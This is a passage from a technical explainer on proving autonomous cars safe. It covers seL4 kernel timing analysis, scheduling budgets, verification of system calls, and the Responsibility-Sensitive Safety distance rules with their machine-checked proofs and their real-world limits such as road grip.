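Heiser's group is now rebuilding the analysis for RISC-V, whose open processor designs let researchers work out the latencies themselves. The group adapted Heptane, an open-source tool designed for ordinary applications. Simon Sillitoe, a recent graduate with no experience of WCET analysis, did the work in five to six months full-time.

The analysis was difficult mostly because of its scale. The kernel has only 154 functions and 50 loops, but the tool has to analyse each function separately for every chain of calls that leads to it. That produces 1.5 million blocks and an integer linear program with 3.1 million variables. At first the cache calculation never finished, because the tool kept processing blocks before it had the results they depended on and had to process them again. With the blocks processed in a better order, the whole analysis takes about three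 hours.

The result is about 21 million cycles for the slowest kernel operation, or 21 milliseconds at 1 GHz. Sillitoe and colleagues call their numbers "currently fairly meaningless". They assumed that every instruction that does not use memory takes 3 cycles, that a main memory access takes 100, and that every loop runs at most 10 times. They also had not yet excluded routes that the code can never take. Excluding them will lower the figure, but real loop limits could raise it, since the 2017 analysis found limits as high as 8,192 passes. The run shows that the tool can process the whole kernel, but it does not yet give a bound for any real chip.

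With the same placeholder values, an interrupt takes about 470,000 cycles and a message on the kernel's optimised route takes about 19,000. The 21 million cycles come from the slow system calls. A designer can stop programs from making the slowest calls by withholding the capabilities for them, as in the static system of 2017, so the bound for a car could be much lower than the whole kernel's.

Replacing the placeholders requires two kinds of evidence. The tools that carry proved loop limits from the C code to the machine code now run on the RISC-V kernel. However, a few loops have no fixed limit because they go through lists whose length depends on the system, such as the new scheduler's queues. For these loops, designers will have to supply a maximum list length or the developers will have to add preemption points.

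The latencies will come from the CVA6, an open RISC-V processor core. Engineers at the German company PlanV Tech simulate each of its execution units on random inputs and record the longest delay. A model checker then searches systematically for a longer delay and either finds one or proves that none exists. The engineers expect to finish in the first quarter of 2027.

The resulting bound will hold for one build of the kernel on a single CVA6 core, which executes instructions in order. Engineers will have to repeat the analysis whenever they compile a different version. The fast processors in driving computers usually reorder instructions, which makes their timing much harder to model.

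A loose bound might still be good enough for a car, since Manheim's argument depends more on the limit being certain than on it being short. If ρ is half a second, one delay of 21 milliseconds uses about 4 per cent of it. If five programs between the sensor and the brakes each had to wait that long once, the total would be 105 milliseconds, or about a fifth of ρ. Such delays would be too long for a controller that adjusts the brakes every 10 milliseconds, but probably not for the decision to start braking.

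### Budgets and the response time of a braking task

A program also has to wait for other programs. The braking task cannot always have the highest priority because, as Heiser (2026) points out in *MCS safety*, less critical tasks sometimes have tighter deadlines and must interrupt the critical ones. A network driver, for example, may have only a millisecond or two to collect incoming data before new data overwrite them, while the braking task can wait longer. But if the driver has priority and gets stuck in a loop, the braking task never runs.

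*It's Time* (Lyons and Heiser, 2016) describes a way for seL4 to protect critical deadlines at the expense of less critical tasks when there is too much work. In the resulting mixed-criticality version, programs need a capability to use processor time, as they do for memory. The capability refers to a scheduling context, which contains a period and a budget no longer than that period. A device driver with a budget of 1 millisecond and a period of 5 milliseconds gets at most 1 millisecond of processor time in every 5, whatever its priority. A thread with no scheduling context cannot run.

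Engineers can then calculate a limit on the braking task's response time, R, with a standard formula for tasks with fixed priorities:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

C is the processor time the braking task needs, and B is the longest it may have to wait for the kernel to finish a call for another program. The sum covers every task j with higher priority. The brackets round up to a whole number, so ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ is how many times task j can run during the response. R appears on both sides of the equation because a longer response leaves time for more interruptions.

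Suppose the braking task needs 4 milliseconds and B is 1 millisecond, the 2017 bound for a static system. The network driver may use 1 millisecond in every 5, and a program that reads the radar may use 2 in every 10. Each task's time includes the kernel time it causes. The braking task, B and one run of each of the other programs add up to 8 milliseconds. The driver can run twice in that time, which raises the total to 9. Nothing else can run again within 9 milliseconds, so R is 9 milliseconds.

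If programs can make every system call, B rises to 12 milliseconds and the same calculation gives an R of 28 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 26 centimetres in the extra 19 milliseconds. If the driver had no budget and could run indefinitely, R would have no upper limit.

The proof for the mixed-criticality kernel on RISC-V now covers the code that enforces these budgets, and work on it uncovered several of the bugs that the seL4 Foundation fixed in version 16.0.0. The proof doesn't provide a value for B, and there is currently no sound one. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a framework for proving that deadlines are met when untrusted programs are also running. It places this framework after the WCET analysis, so the group hasn't built it yet.

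The 4-millisecond figure for the braking task also needs a proof. The 2017 tools could analyse application code as well as the kernel, but only code written in a restricted form of C without floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle decimal numbers. Developers would have to do the braking calculations in whole numbers or use another tool.

### Shared memory and graphics processors

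The formula assumes that C does not depend on what other cores are doing, which is usually false on a multicore chip because the cores share caches and a connection to main memory. A program on one core can push the braking task's data out of a shared cache, or make the task wait for memory, without taking any of the task's processor time. Kaestner, Huembert and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors*, stress that the scheduling algorithm does not control this interference. seL4's budgets don't control it either, because they limit how long a program runs, not how much memory traffic it causes.

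On a sufficiently simple chip, one can calculate a limit on the delay that other cores cause. Pedroni (2026), in *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures*, proves that each memory access by a critical task waits at most (N − 1) × L, where N is the number of cores and L is the time one main-memory access takes. In the worst case, every other core makes a request at the same moment and the chip serves the critical task last. With four cores and an access time of 100 nanoseconds, the extra wait is up to 300 nanoseconds. If the braking task makes 10,000 such accesses, it may need 3 milliseconds more. C then rises from 4 milliseconds to 7, and R from 9 to 15, not counting interference with the kernel's own accesses.

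The theorem requires a shared cache in which each address can be stored in only one place, cores that handle one cache miss at a time, and main memory that serves one request at a time. Most commercial processors meet none of these conditions, because each one reduces speed. The theorem also excludes direct memory access by devices such as cameras. Pedroni, who founded a chip company, intends the result for custom safety processors and reports no measurements on real hardware.

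Another approach is to reduce the sharing through time protection, which seL4 researchers are developing. It divides the large caches among programs, clears the small ones when the kernel switches programs, and makes each switch take a fixed time. They designed it to stop programs from learning secrets by timing their own memory accesses, but it should also make the braking task's timing depend less on other programs. On common processors the cache partitions must be equal in size, which wastes memory. A RISC-V research platform now allows partitions of different sizes and has an instruction that clears a core's caches and then waits until a set time. Choosing that time safely requires the WCET of the switch, so time protection also needs the unfinished analysis. Even with separate cache partitions, programs on different cores still compete for main memory.

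Deadlines are even harder to guarantee on graphics processors, which run the neural networks in many driving systems. These processors execute thousands of operations in parallel, and their makers publish little about how the hardware orders the work or how long each instruction can take. In driving computers they often share main memory with the ordinary cores, so perception and braking software can slow each other down. seL4's budgets do not limit how long a graphics processor runs, because a job can continue after the program that submitted it has used up its budget.

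A typical vision network does the same amount of arithmetic for every image, whether the road is empty or crowded, so its running time varies less than that of most software. Later steps, such as tracking each object from one image to the next, take longer in heavy traffic. In practice, engineers measure the running time over many images and add a margin. At 30 images a second, a delay that occurs once in a million images would happen about once every nine hours of driving, which is fairly common across a fleet.

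A designer can set a deadline for the graphics processor's perception results and treat a late result like a failed sensor. Engineers then measure how often results are late, as they would measure a sensor's failure rate. They need to prove a response time only for the program that checks the deadline, not for the graphics processor.

### What a verified program can assume about a system call

To prove a brake controller correct, engineers need to know exactly what each of its system calls does, as well as how long the call takes. They usually write a call's effects as a Hoare triple, {P} call {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before the call, condition Q holds after it. The seL4 reference manual describes these effects in English, but Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that nobody has fully proved that the calls have them.

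This is consistent with the functional correctness proof, which shows only that the C code matches the abstract specification. The specification is a long, detailed model of the whole kernel, and somebody still has to prove that it implies the short statements application developers rely on. Sison, a researcher at UNSW Sydney, calls this missing step the kernel–userland gap, where "userland" means everything that runs outside the kernel.

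The call seL4_Recv shows why the step is difficult. Suppose the brake controller uses it to wait for a signal from the planner. A proof of the controller would assume that, when the call returns, the result correctly identifies the signal, the controller's memory is still in place, and no other program has gained write access to that memory.

If the signal is already waiting, the kernel handles the call in one step. Even for this case, Sison found that the existing theorems were mostly too general and that the proof needed more specific ones. If there is no signal yet, the kernel suspends the controller and runs other programs. It may handle any number of interrupts and unrelated system calls before the planner calls seL4_Signal and wakes the controller. The controller's developer sees a single call, but the kernel proofs treat each of these events separately. A proof of the whole call must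 therefore show that none of these events changes anything the controller relies on.

Sison found no earlier kernel project that had proved such a property for a call that waits for another program. CertiKOS had verified a call that waits for input or output, and Verve had avoided the problem by offering only functions that never wait.

By July 2026 Sison's team had proved that the kernel's code for receiving signals leaves most of the relevant state unchanged. They had also proved that the code returns the right result if a signal is pending and otherwise correctly records that a program is waiting. They were still combining the separate steps into one theorem, and described the proofs as almost complete for some cases. They planned to cover next the other calls used by the Microkit, the standard toolkit for building fixed systems on seL4.

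In the meantime, anyone who verifies a program on seL4 has to assume the missing properties. Researchers at UNSW did so when they verified the Microkit's main message loop. According to the seL4 Foundation, Galois did the same in its Ethernet driver proof by replacing the system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications. These assumptions are probably true, since developers have used the calls for years, but testing may never reveal a rare exception.

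AI may close this gap sooner than the timing gap. The kernel's specification already exists and the properties to prove are fairly short, so the task resembles what AI agents did for the xv6 proof. Closing the timing gap requires sound instruction latencies, which depend on access to the processor's design, and most manufacturers keep that design secret.

A Hoare triple of this kind applies only to calls that return. If the planner has crashed, its signal never arrives, and the brake controller waits forever. A designer can have a timer signal the same channel, so that the controller wakes after, say, 50 milliseconds and starts to brake by itself. The timer's driver then also needs a proof, and the 50 milliseconds count towards ρ.

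## Formal driving rules: the safe distance and the proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, separate functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything in it works. A verified kernel contributes nothing to nominal safety, because a car whose software meets every deadline can still follow a van too closely. The three researchers, who worked at Mobileye, designed RSS to make nominal safety provable. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* relies on RSS because proving that a car drives safely requires a formal definition of safe driving.

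### Why no car can be absolutely safe

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides, has no absolutely safe action, because it cannot escape if the other cars all close in. It could avoid such positions only by never using a road with more than two lanes, which the researchers equate with staying in the parking lot.

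RSS is instead based on the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law that covers compensation for harm. People must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others, but they need not prepare for everything others might conceivably do. A careful driver leaves room in case the van ahead brakes hard, but does not plan for it to reverse at full speed. RSS defines reasonable care with numbers, such as the hardest braking that a driver must expect from the vehicle ahead.

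The rules had to match people's own judgements of fault without making the car so timid that it blocks traffic. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would be useless in a busy city. Engineers also had to be able to check that the car complied with the rules. This is difficult if a harmless-looking action can lead to a crash much later, because they would have to follow every possible future. The rules therefore let the car judge its safety from current positions and speeds.

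RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in front of others recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, not something you take.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* illustrates the fifth rule with an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must veer into the next lane if it can do so without hitting anyone else, even if that breaks a rule about lane markings.

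"Recklessly" is too vague for a proof, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replace such words with distances and accelerations.

### The safe distance behind another vehicle

Suppose an autonomous car follows a van on a single-lane road, and neither vehicle ever reverses. In the worst case that RSS considers, the van suddenly brakes hard. The car takes a time ρ to react, during which it may be speeding up, and then brakes more gently than the van. The gap is safe if the car stops without touching the van.

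Let v be the car's speed and w the van's. The car accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes at b or more, and the van never brakes harder than B. During the response time the car covers at most vρ + aρ²/2, and its speed rises to at most v + aρ. Braking from that speed takes up to another (v + aρ)²/(2b). The van needs at least w²/(2B) to stop. The gap has to make up the difference, so the safe distance is

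d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)).

This formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, so the proof must also show that they don't touch earlier. Until the van stops, it loses speed faster than the car, so the car's speed relative to the van keeps rising. The gap may grow at first if the van is faster, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both vehicles are at rest. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start, when the vehicles are already apart, or at the end, when the formula ensures a gap.

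For example, suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The car covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s before it starts to brake, then needs another 124 metres to stop. The van stops in 56 metres. The safe distance is 15.4 + 124 − 56, or about 83 metres.

Most of those 83 metres come from the assumption that the car brakes only half as hard as the van. If the car could count on braking almost as hard, it would need about 21 metres. If the van could stop instantly, the safe distance would rise to 139 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A high B makes it less likely that a real van will brake harder than the proof assumes, but also makes the car drive more defensively. They want regulators to choose the values, because these determine what every driver may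 assume about everyone else.

If each car is 5 metres long, a lane of cars travelling at 30 m/s with 83-metre gaps carries about 1,200 cars an hour. With the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach, it would carry nearly 1,700. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies the same formula to air taxis flying in single file, notes that the rule ensures safety but does not guarantee anything about traffic flow.

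The formula also depends on b being smaller than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume this in the middle of their proof but leave it out of their definition of the safe distance. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, states the condition explicitly and calls it crucial. Without it, the smallest gap can occur while both vehicles are still moving. Suppose the car brakes at 8 m/s² and follows a loaded lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula then gives a safe distance of zero, because the car stops much sooner than the lorry. But the car would hit the lorry from any gap under about 2.4 metres, since it is still speeding up when the lorry starts to brake. A designer could violate this condition by following the original paper's advice that b can be larger for robotic cars, which brake better than people do. Keeping b at or below B in the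 calculation avoids the problem, and in this case requires a gap of about 27 metres.

### From milliseconds to metres

Computer timing enters the rule through ρ. If ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds in the motorway example, the safe distance rises from 83.2 to 88.7 metres. In general, the safe distance grows by (v + aρ)(1 + a/b) metres for each second of delay, which is about 55 metres here. Of the extra 5.5 metres in the example, the car travels 3.2 during the added tenth of a second. The rest allows for a longer braking distance, because the car may gain speed during the delay.

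In the earlier scheduling example, letting programs make every system call lengthened the braking task's response by 19 milliseconds. At 30 m/s, the same rate turns this into about a metre of extra following distance. Other stages probably matter more than the kernel, because ρ also includes the wait for the next camera image, the perception software's running time and the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

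If the car responds later than ρ, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if it follows at exactly 83.2 metres and starts to brake a tenth of a second late, in the worst case it hits the stationary van at about 24 km/h. A real car would probably avoid this by braking harder than 4 m/s², but the proof does not depend on that ability.

In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz measured how much ρ can vary within one system. Their car can plan its path on board or send the task to a nearby server over a 5G network. In simulation, they made an object appear in front of the car and timed the car's reaction, repeating this 500 times. Ninety-nine per cent of the reactions came within 0.319 seconds when the car planned on board and within 0.450 seconds when it used the server. With the motorway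 values, the safe distance is 73 metres for on-board planning and 80 metres for the server.

Dehler and colleagues therefore add a "guarded" state to RSS. If the gap is too short for the server's delay but still long enough for the car to switch to its own planner and respond, the car keeps using the server but gets its own planner ready. In the motorway example, this covers gaps between about 76 and 80 metres. Preparing the planner cuts the switching time from 96 milliseconds to 54. But in eight drives on real roads, the situation went straight from safe to dangerous four times, which left no time to prepare.

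The theorem requires ρ to be a maximum, so a limit that covers 99 per cent of cases is too weak. At ten planning cycles a second, one late response in a hundred means the car responds late about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues accept this because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later and will probably be on time. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but a tenth of a second corresponds to 5.5 metres at motorway speed. A provable bound needs either a proved maximum or a calculation that includes the measured rate of late responses.

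### Sideways distance and the proper response

On a road with several lanes, a car also has to keep a safe distance sideways. RSS measures positions along and across the lane, so a bend counts as a straight road. By the same reasoning as before, RSS calculates how far each of two neighbouring cars could move towards the other if it accelerated sideways for a time ρ and then slowed its sideways movement to zero. The lateral safe distance is the sum of the two movements plus a small margin, μ, because no car can hold a perfectly straight line.

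Suppose sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 m/s², sideways braking is at least 0.8 m/s², ρ is 0.5 seconds and μ is 10 centimetres. Two cars driving straight then need 16 centimetres between them. If one is moving sideways towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 63 centimetres.

A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Being too close in one direction is normal, since cars driving side by side are always too close lengthwise and a car directly behind another is always too close sideways. A car's "proper response" depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car must start to brake within the response time ρ and continue until the gap is safe or it has stopped. If it was the sideways distance, both cars must stop moving closer together in that direction.

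Suppose a driver travelling at 30 m/s in the next lane, 30 metres ahead of the autonomous car, starts to move into its lane. The lengthwise gap is already too short, so under RSS the situation becomes dangerous once the lateral gap is too short as well. The driver must then stop moving across. A driver who carries on has broken the rules and is at fault for any resulting crash.

In this case, the basic response does not require the autonomous car to brake, because the lateral distance became unsafe last. The fifth rule applies when another road user fails to respond properly. It requires the car to look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or moving aside, that avoids the crash, restores a safe distance and respects the car's duties to everyone else. In its search, the car assumes that the other vehicle will keep its current acceleration, or will stop if it is slowing down. This prediction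 may be wrong, so the manoeuvre may fail, and in some situations no such manoeuvre exists.

When two cars meet head-on on a narrow road, both have to brake. RSS requires harder braking from the car driving against the direction of the lane. With the earlier values of ρ and a, if both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², they need about 44 metres between them.

### Why compliant cars do not collide

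The safe distance covers a single episode of braking, but a car has to stay safe for as long as it drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that it does. For the one-lane road, they show that the gap is safe at each of a series of moments t₁, t₂, t₃, …, and that no collision happens between one moment and the next.

The series begins at t₁, when the car first starts to drive. The gap is safe then, because a compliant car does not set off when it is too close. Suppose the gap is safe at some moment in the series. If it stays safe from then on, the car never hits the van, since two vehicles cannot touch without first coming too close. Otherwise there is a first moment, t_b, at which the gap becomes unsafe, and at that moment it is still as large as the formula requires. From t_b on, the car accelerates by at most a for no longer than ρ and then brakes at b or more, as the formula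 assumes, so it could stop without touching the van. If the gap becomes safe again before the car stops, that is the next moment in the series. If the car stops first, it waits until the gap is safe, and the next moment is when it sets off again. The same reasoning applies from that moment, however long the journey.

The proof handles a road with many cars by taking them two at a time. This works because RSS duties never conflict on such a road. Each nearby vehicle limits how much the car may accelerate, and if the car obeys the strictest limit, it obeys them all. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached quickly from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at once. Where routes cross at junctions, duties measured along different routes can conflict, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add separate definitions for right of way.

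The theorem for the one-lane road is that a car that responds properly never hits the vehicle in front, provided that vehicle never reverses or brakes harder than B. For several parallel lanes, it is that no two cars collide if all cars respond properly at all times. So if a compliant car collides with another car, the other car broke the rules. The theorem does not limit how often such collisions happen.

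The theorem also does not show that the compliant car is blameless in the everyday sense, because RSS defines the responsible party as the one that failed to respond properly. Suppose B is 8 m/s² and a driver brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child. An RSS car following at the minimum distance could hit that driver's car from behind. Under the RSS definitions, the driver in front broke the rules by braking too hard. Few people would agree, but the crash would not count against a bound on at-fault crashes.

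In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) separate what RSS proves from what it assumes. RSS proves that no collisions occur if all vehicles comply with its rules, a result they call the conditional safety lemma. It assumes that all vehicles do comply. This division makes the proof feasible, because the proof needs no model of how any vehicle works inside. Manheim's proposal has to turn the assumption into a second theorem for the autonomous car itself, about the car's software. For everybody else, Haydon and colleagues rely on law and social pressure, and they keep the rules for pedestrians very mild, such as not jumping onto a highway.

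### A rule as a condition and a response

The original paper mixes legal principles, definitions and proofs, so it can be hard to tell what a new rule would have to satisfy. Hasuo writes each rule as a condition that the car can check immediately from current positions and speeds, and a proper response, which is a strategy for controlling the car. In the one-lane case, the condition is that the gap exceeds d, and the response is to brake at a rate of b or more after a delay of at most ρ.

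Such a pair must satisfy two requirements. If the condition is true, carrying out the response from that moment must not lead to a collision. The response must also follow the five principles, because each vehicle's proof depends on the others behaving responsibly.

Hasuo proves the safety requirement for the one-lane rule as a theorem, but describes the argument for responsibility as informal because the five principles have no formal definition. Hasuo argues that the principles about hitting the vehicle in front and avoiding crashes follow from the safety theorem, and that the other three do not apply on a one-lane road. The informality matters for Manheim's bound, which concerns crashes that the car causes, because RSS gives a mathematical proof that certain behaviour avoids collisions, but concluding that the car is not at fault still requires judgement. Hasuo also excludes events such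 as a comet instantly stopping the vehicle in front, because nobody would blame the car behind.

A rule in this form closely resembles the Hoare triple that describes a system call, with the condition as P and the response in place of the call. But a triple guarantees something only about the final state, and a car must also avoid collisions on the way there. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the logic dFHL, which adds a fourth part for what must stay true throughout. dFHL also adds differential equations, so a program can include the cars' motion. The paper uses RSS conditions to decide when a simpler controller should take over.

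The logic lets engineers divide a complicated manoeuvre into stages. For example, a car in the left lane of a motorway might have to stop at a particular place on the right-hand shoulder. If it only avoids collisions, it may stay behind slow traffic in its lane and drive past the place. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes how an extension called goal-aware RSS handles such a case. Engineers give each stage, such as a lane change, its own response, then work out what must be true beforehand for the whole sequence to be safe and reach its goal.

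The guarantee that includes the extra goal rests on a stronger assumption about other vehicles. In the 2024 model of the manoeuvre, they keep a constant speed, whereas the one-lane rule protects the car even if the van brakes at B without warning. Drivers often speed up or slow down when somebody merges in front of them, so the guarantee with the extra goal covers much less of what happens on a real motorway.

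### Machine-checked proofs of the distance rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs for human readers, who can overlook a missing case. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the lengthwise part with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer programs with continuous motion. In each cycle of their model, the controller compares the gap with the safe distance. If the gap is large enough, the controller may choose any acceleration within the car's limits. Otherwise, it must brake. The cars then move for up to ρ before the controller decides again. Because the proof covers every permitted choice, it applies to any planner that makes only permitted choices, however it works inside.

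The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time round the loop. Here the invariant is that if the rear car braked at b from now on and the front car at B, the rear car would still stop behind the front car. Once a person had found this invariant, only questions of ordinary arithmetic remained. A computer can decide these in principle, but they were too complicated for the prover to finish in a reasonable time, so Strauss and Mitsch had to split them into smaller steps.

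They also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. A manufacturer can therefore shorten the gap only by justifying better values for ρ, a, b or B. Strauss and Mitsch proved both results for cars driving towards each other as well, although in that model both cars brake equally hard.

The safe-distance formula printed in *Slow Down, Move Over* mistakenly gives the extra distance from acceleration a during the response time ρ as a/2 instead of aρ²/2. With a = 3 m/s² and ρ = 0.5 seconds, the result is 1.1 metres too long, which is harmless. With ρ = 2 seconds, it is 4.5 metres too short. The prover almost certainly did not check this version, because its distance is both safe and the shortest possible only when ρ is exactly 1 second. The proof is probably fine, but an engineer who used the printed formula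 in a car would not be using the one that the prover checked.

Strauss and Mitsch reduce that danger by automatically translating the verified controller into Python, with a proof that the translation preserves safety. The proof treats the computer's decimal numbers as exact, so it doesn't cover rounding errors or special values like the one that made the brake limiter fail. They also generate monitors, small programs that check whether the cars' behaviour still matches the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one step too long, and the monitor raised an alarm early enough for the proper response to prevent a collision.

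Strauss and Mitsch did not prove the sideways rules. A car has to stop before it can reverse, so they could treat the two lengthwise cases separately. But a car can drift left and then right without stopping in between, so their invariants do not apply to sideways motion. The machine-checked result therefore covers collisions with the vehicle in front but not cutting in.

Another team rebuilt the one-lane case in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. To verify it, they had to correct shortcomings in both the original model and the pencil-and-paper proof. The basic idea still holds, and cars that follow the rules avoid each other in the corrected version.

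Rizaldi and Immler (2026), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, start from the law instead of RSS. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires drivers to keep a safe distance but does not specify the distance, so a manufacturer could be liable for a crash without having known the limit. They give a definition from which the distance can be calculated and programs that check whether a car is keeping it, with proofs for both. The 2026 document is the current version of a formalisation that accompanied an earlier paper. A court or regulator could use such a checker on recorded data after a crash, and a car could use it to test a planned path before following it.

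### Intersections

The distance rule does not make a car safe at an intersection. Haydon and colleagues report that a simulated car behaved dangerously at one even though a published RSS software library was supervising it. The library had essentially applied the one-lane rule, which doesn't cover a car turning across oncoming traffic.

They wanted a condition for one such case, in which traffic drives on the left and the autonomous car is turning right across the path of an oncoming car. The autonomous car's proper response is to brake as hard as possible. This is safe only if it stops before the area where the paths cross, or if the two cars are never in that area at the same time. Whether braking is safe therefore depends on which car gets there first and on how the oncoming driver reacts, which produces many cases for a person to work through.

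Haydon and colleagues described each car's position, speed and reaction timer separately, and a program combined these descriptions. The program then worked backwards from the situations in which both cars are in the shared area to find which starting positions and speeds could never lead there. This took a couple of minutes and a few simple hints from the researchers. The resulting condition covers everything the oncoming driver may do, provided that the driver starts to brake within ρ once the autonomous car is in the way. The condition depends on about 1,000 lines of the group's own code and on two existing tools, Z3 and Mathematica, and a bug in any of these could make it wrong.

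To test it, they simulated 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each with eight different accelerations for the oncoming car, for a total of 23,328 runs.

| | Condition true | Condition false |
|---|---|---|
| A collision in at least one of the eight runs | 0 | 558 |
| No collision in any run | 2,296 | 62 |

No collision followed when the condition was true, as the proof requires. The simulator used the same assumptions as the proof, so this result tests the program that derived the condition, not whether real drivers behave like the model. The 62 cases in the last row are more informative because they show how often the condition might be stricter than necessary. They are a tenth of the cases in which the condition was false, and some may still be dangerous, since the oncoming driver could do something that none of the eight runs included.

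A car that fails this condition may still be safe if it can accelerate out of the junction instead of braking. Accelerating would need its own condition and proof, as would every other manoeuvre and road layout the car has to handle.

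## Where the driving rules' assumptions fail on real roads

The proofs about RSS take ρ, a, b and B as given. The car's own brakes and tyres must deliver at least the minimum braking b on the road where it needs them, and a vehicle that the car's engineers have never inspected must brake no harder than the maximum B. RSS also makes assumptions about what pedestrians and unseen drivers will do.

### Grip and braking

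In the earlier motorway example, with both vehicles travelling at 30 m/s, the safe distance was about 83 metres because the car could be relied on to brake at 4 m/s². If ice limits its braking to 2 m/s², it needs 248 metres to stop instead of 124, and the safe distance rises to about 207 metres. A car that had kept the 83-metre gap would hit the stationary van at about 80 km/h.

This calculation assumes the van still brakes at 8 m/s². If the ice also halves the van's braking, the safe distance is about 151 metres. But two vehicles on the same road can have different grip. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a vehicle braking hard on cleared tyre tracks in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side of the tracks, brakes on ice. A weather service that reports average conditions for the area cannot rule this out, because braking depends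 on the surface under each tyre during those few seconds.

Slopes and bends also change b. On a 10 per cent downhill slope, gravity reduces both vehicles' braking by about 1 m/s², which raises the safe distance from 83 metres to about 115. In a bend, the tyres have to turn the car as well as slow it. If they can provide 5 m/s² in total on a wet road and the turn uses 4, only 3 remain for braking, because the two forces act at right angles. Overheated or wet brakes and cold or worn tyres also lengthen the stop.

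The maximum braking of the vehicle in front, B, is harder to know. Koopman and colleagues write that most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that some on public roads probably can. Owners fit better brakes and tyres, and some tyre materials grip so well that there is no convenient physical upper limit. If the van brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a car following at 83 metres could hit it at about 34 km/h. If the van hits a fallen boulder, it will stop faster than any brakes could stop it.

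Three years before Hasuo's paper, Koopman and colleagues also noticed that the original formula fails when the rear car brakes better than the one in front, and they published a corrected version. Mathematics was enough to fix the formula, but finding the true values of b and B takes measurements on real vehicles and roads.

### What caution costs in traffic

Engineers could avoid most of these problems by assuming very pessimistic values, but the gaps between vehicles would soon become too long to be practical. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two vehicles travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. The last column below shows how many cars an hour a lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the calculated distance.

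| Car brakes at least at | Vehicle ahead brakes at most at | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 0.7 g | 27 m | 2,800 |
| 0.6 g | 1.0 g | 41 m | 2,000 |
| 0.4 g | 1.0 g | 70 m | 1,200 |
| 0.1 g | 1.0 g | 338 m | 260 |
| 0.05 g | 1.0 g | 695 m | 130 |

At 90 km/h, a two-second gap is 50 metres, which allows about 1,600 cars an hour per lane. If a manufacturer used one set of values for both dry roads and ice, the flow would fall by more than 90 per cent. These figures come from a formula for steady traffic, not from measurements. On a real motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a gap of several hundred metres, and the car would have to slow down each time to restore it.

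Even a very large gap may not prevent a collision. In one of Koopman and colleagues' examples, a car follows far behind another into a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The lead car slides through the valley and partway up the other side, then slides back down and hits the following car, which cannot stop either.

Intel, which owned Mobileye when it promoted the rules to the industry, presented the choice of values as a strength. In its promotional sheet *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, it explains that users can adjust the values to the situation, the country or the operating domain so that societies and regulators accept them. That is reasonable for values that express a social choice, such as how assertively a car may merge. But if a regulator lowers B to keep traffic moving, vans will still brake as hard as before.

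The sheet also contains the claim that because RSS can be proved correct, testing is needed "only to ensure the implementation matches the specification". The paper by Koopman and colleagues, which Intel funded and its employee Weast co-wrote, doesn't support this. It is largely a list of other things to test, starting with whether the car can brake as hard as the specification assumes.

### Small regions with separate proofs

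Koopman and colleagues' solution is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs. One region might be a dry, fairly flat divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another an icy road on a steep hill. Each has its own limits on braking, slope and speed, so engineers can prove a safe distance for the worst case within that region and test it on a track. The car can use a short gap on a dry road and a long one on ice. If it is outside every planned region, it switches to a defensive mode, which usually means stopping.

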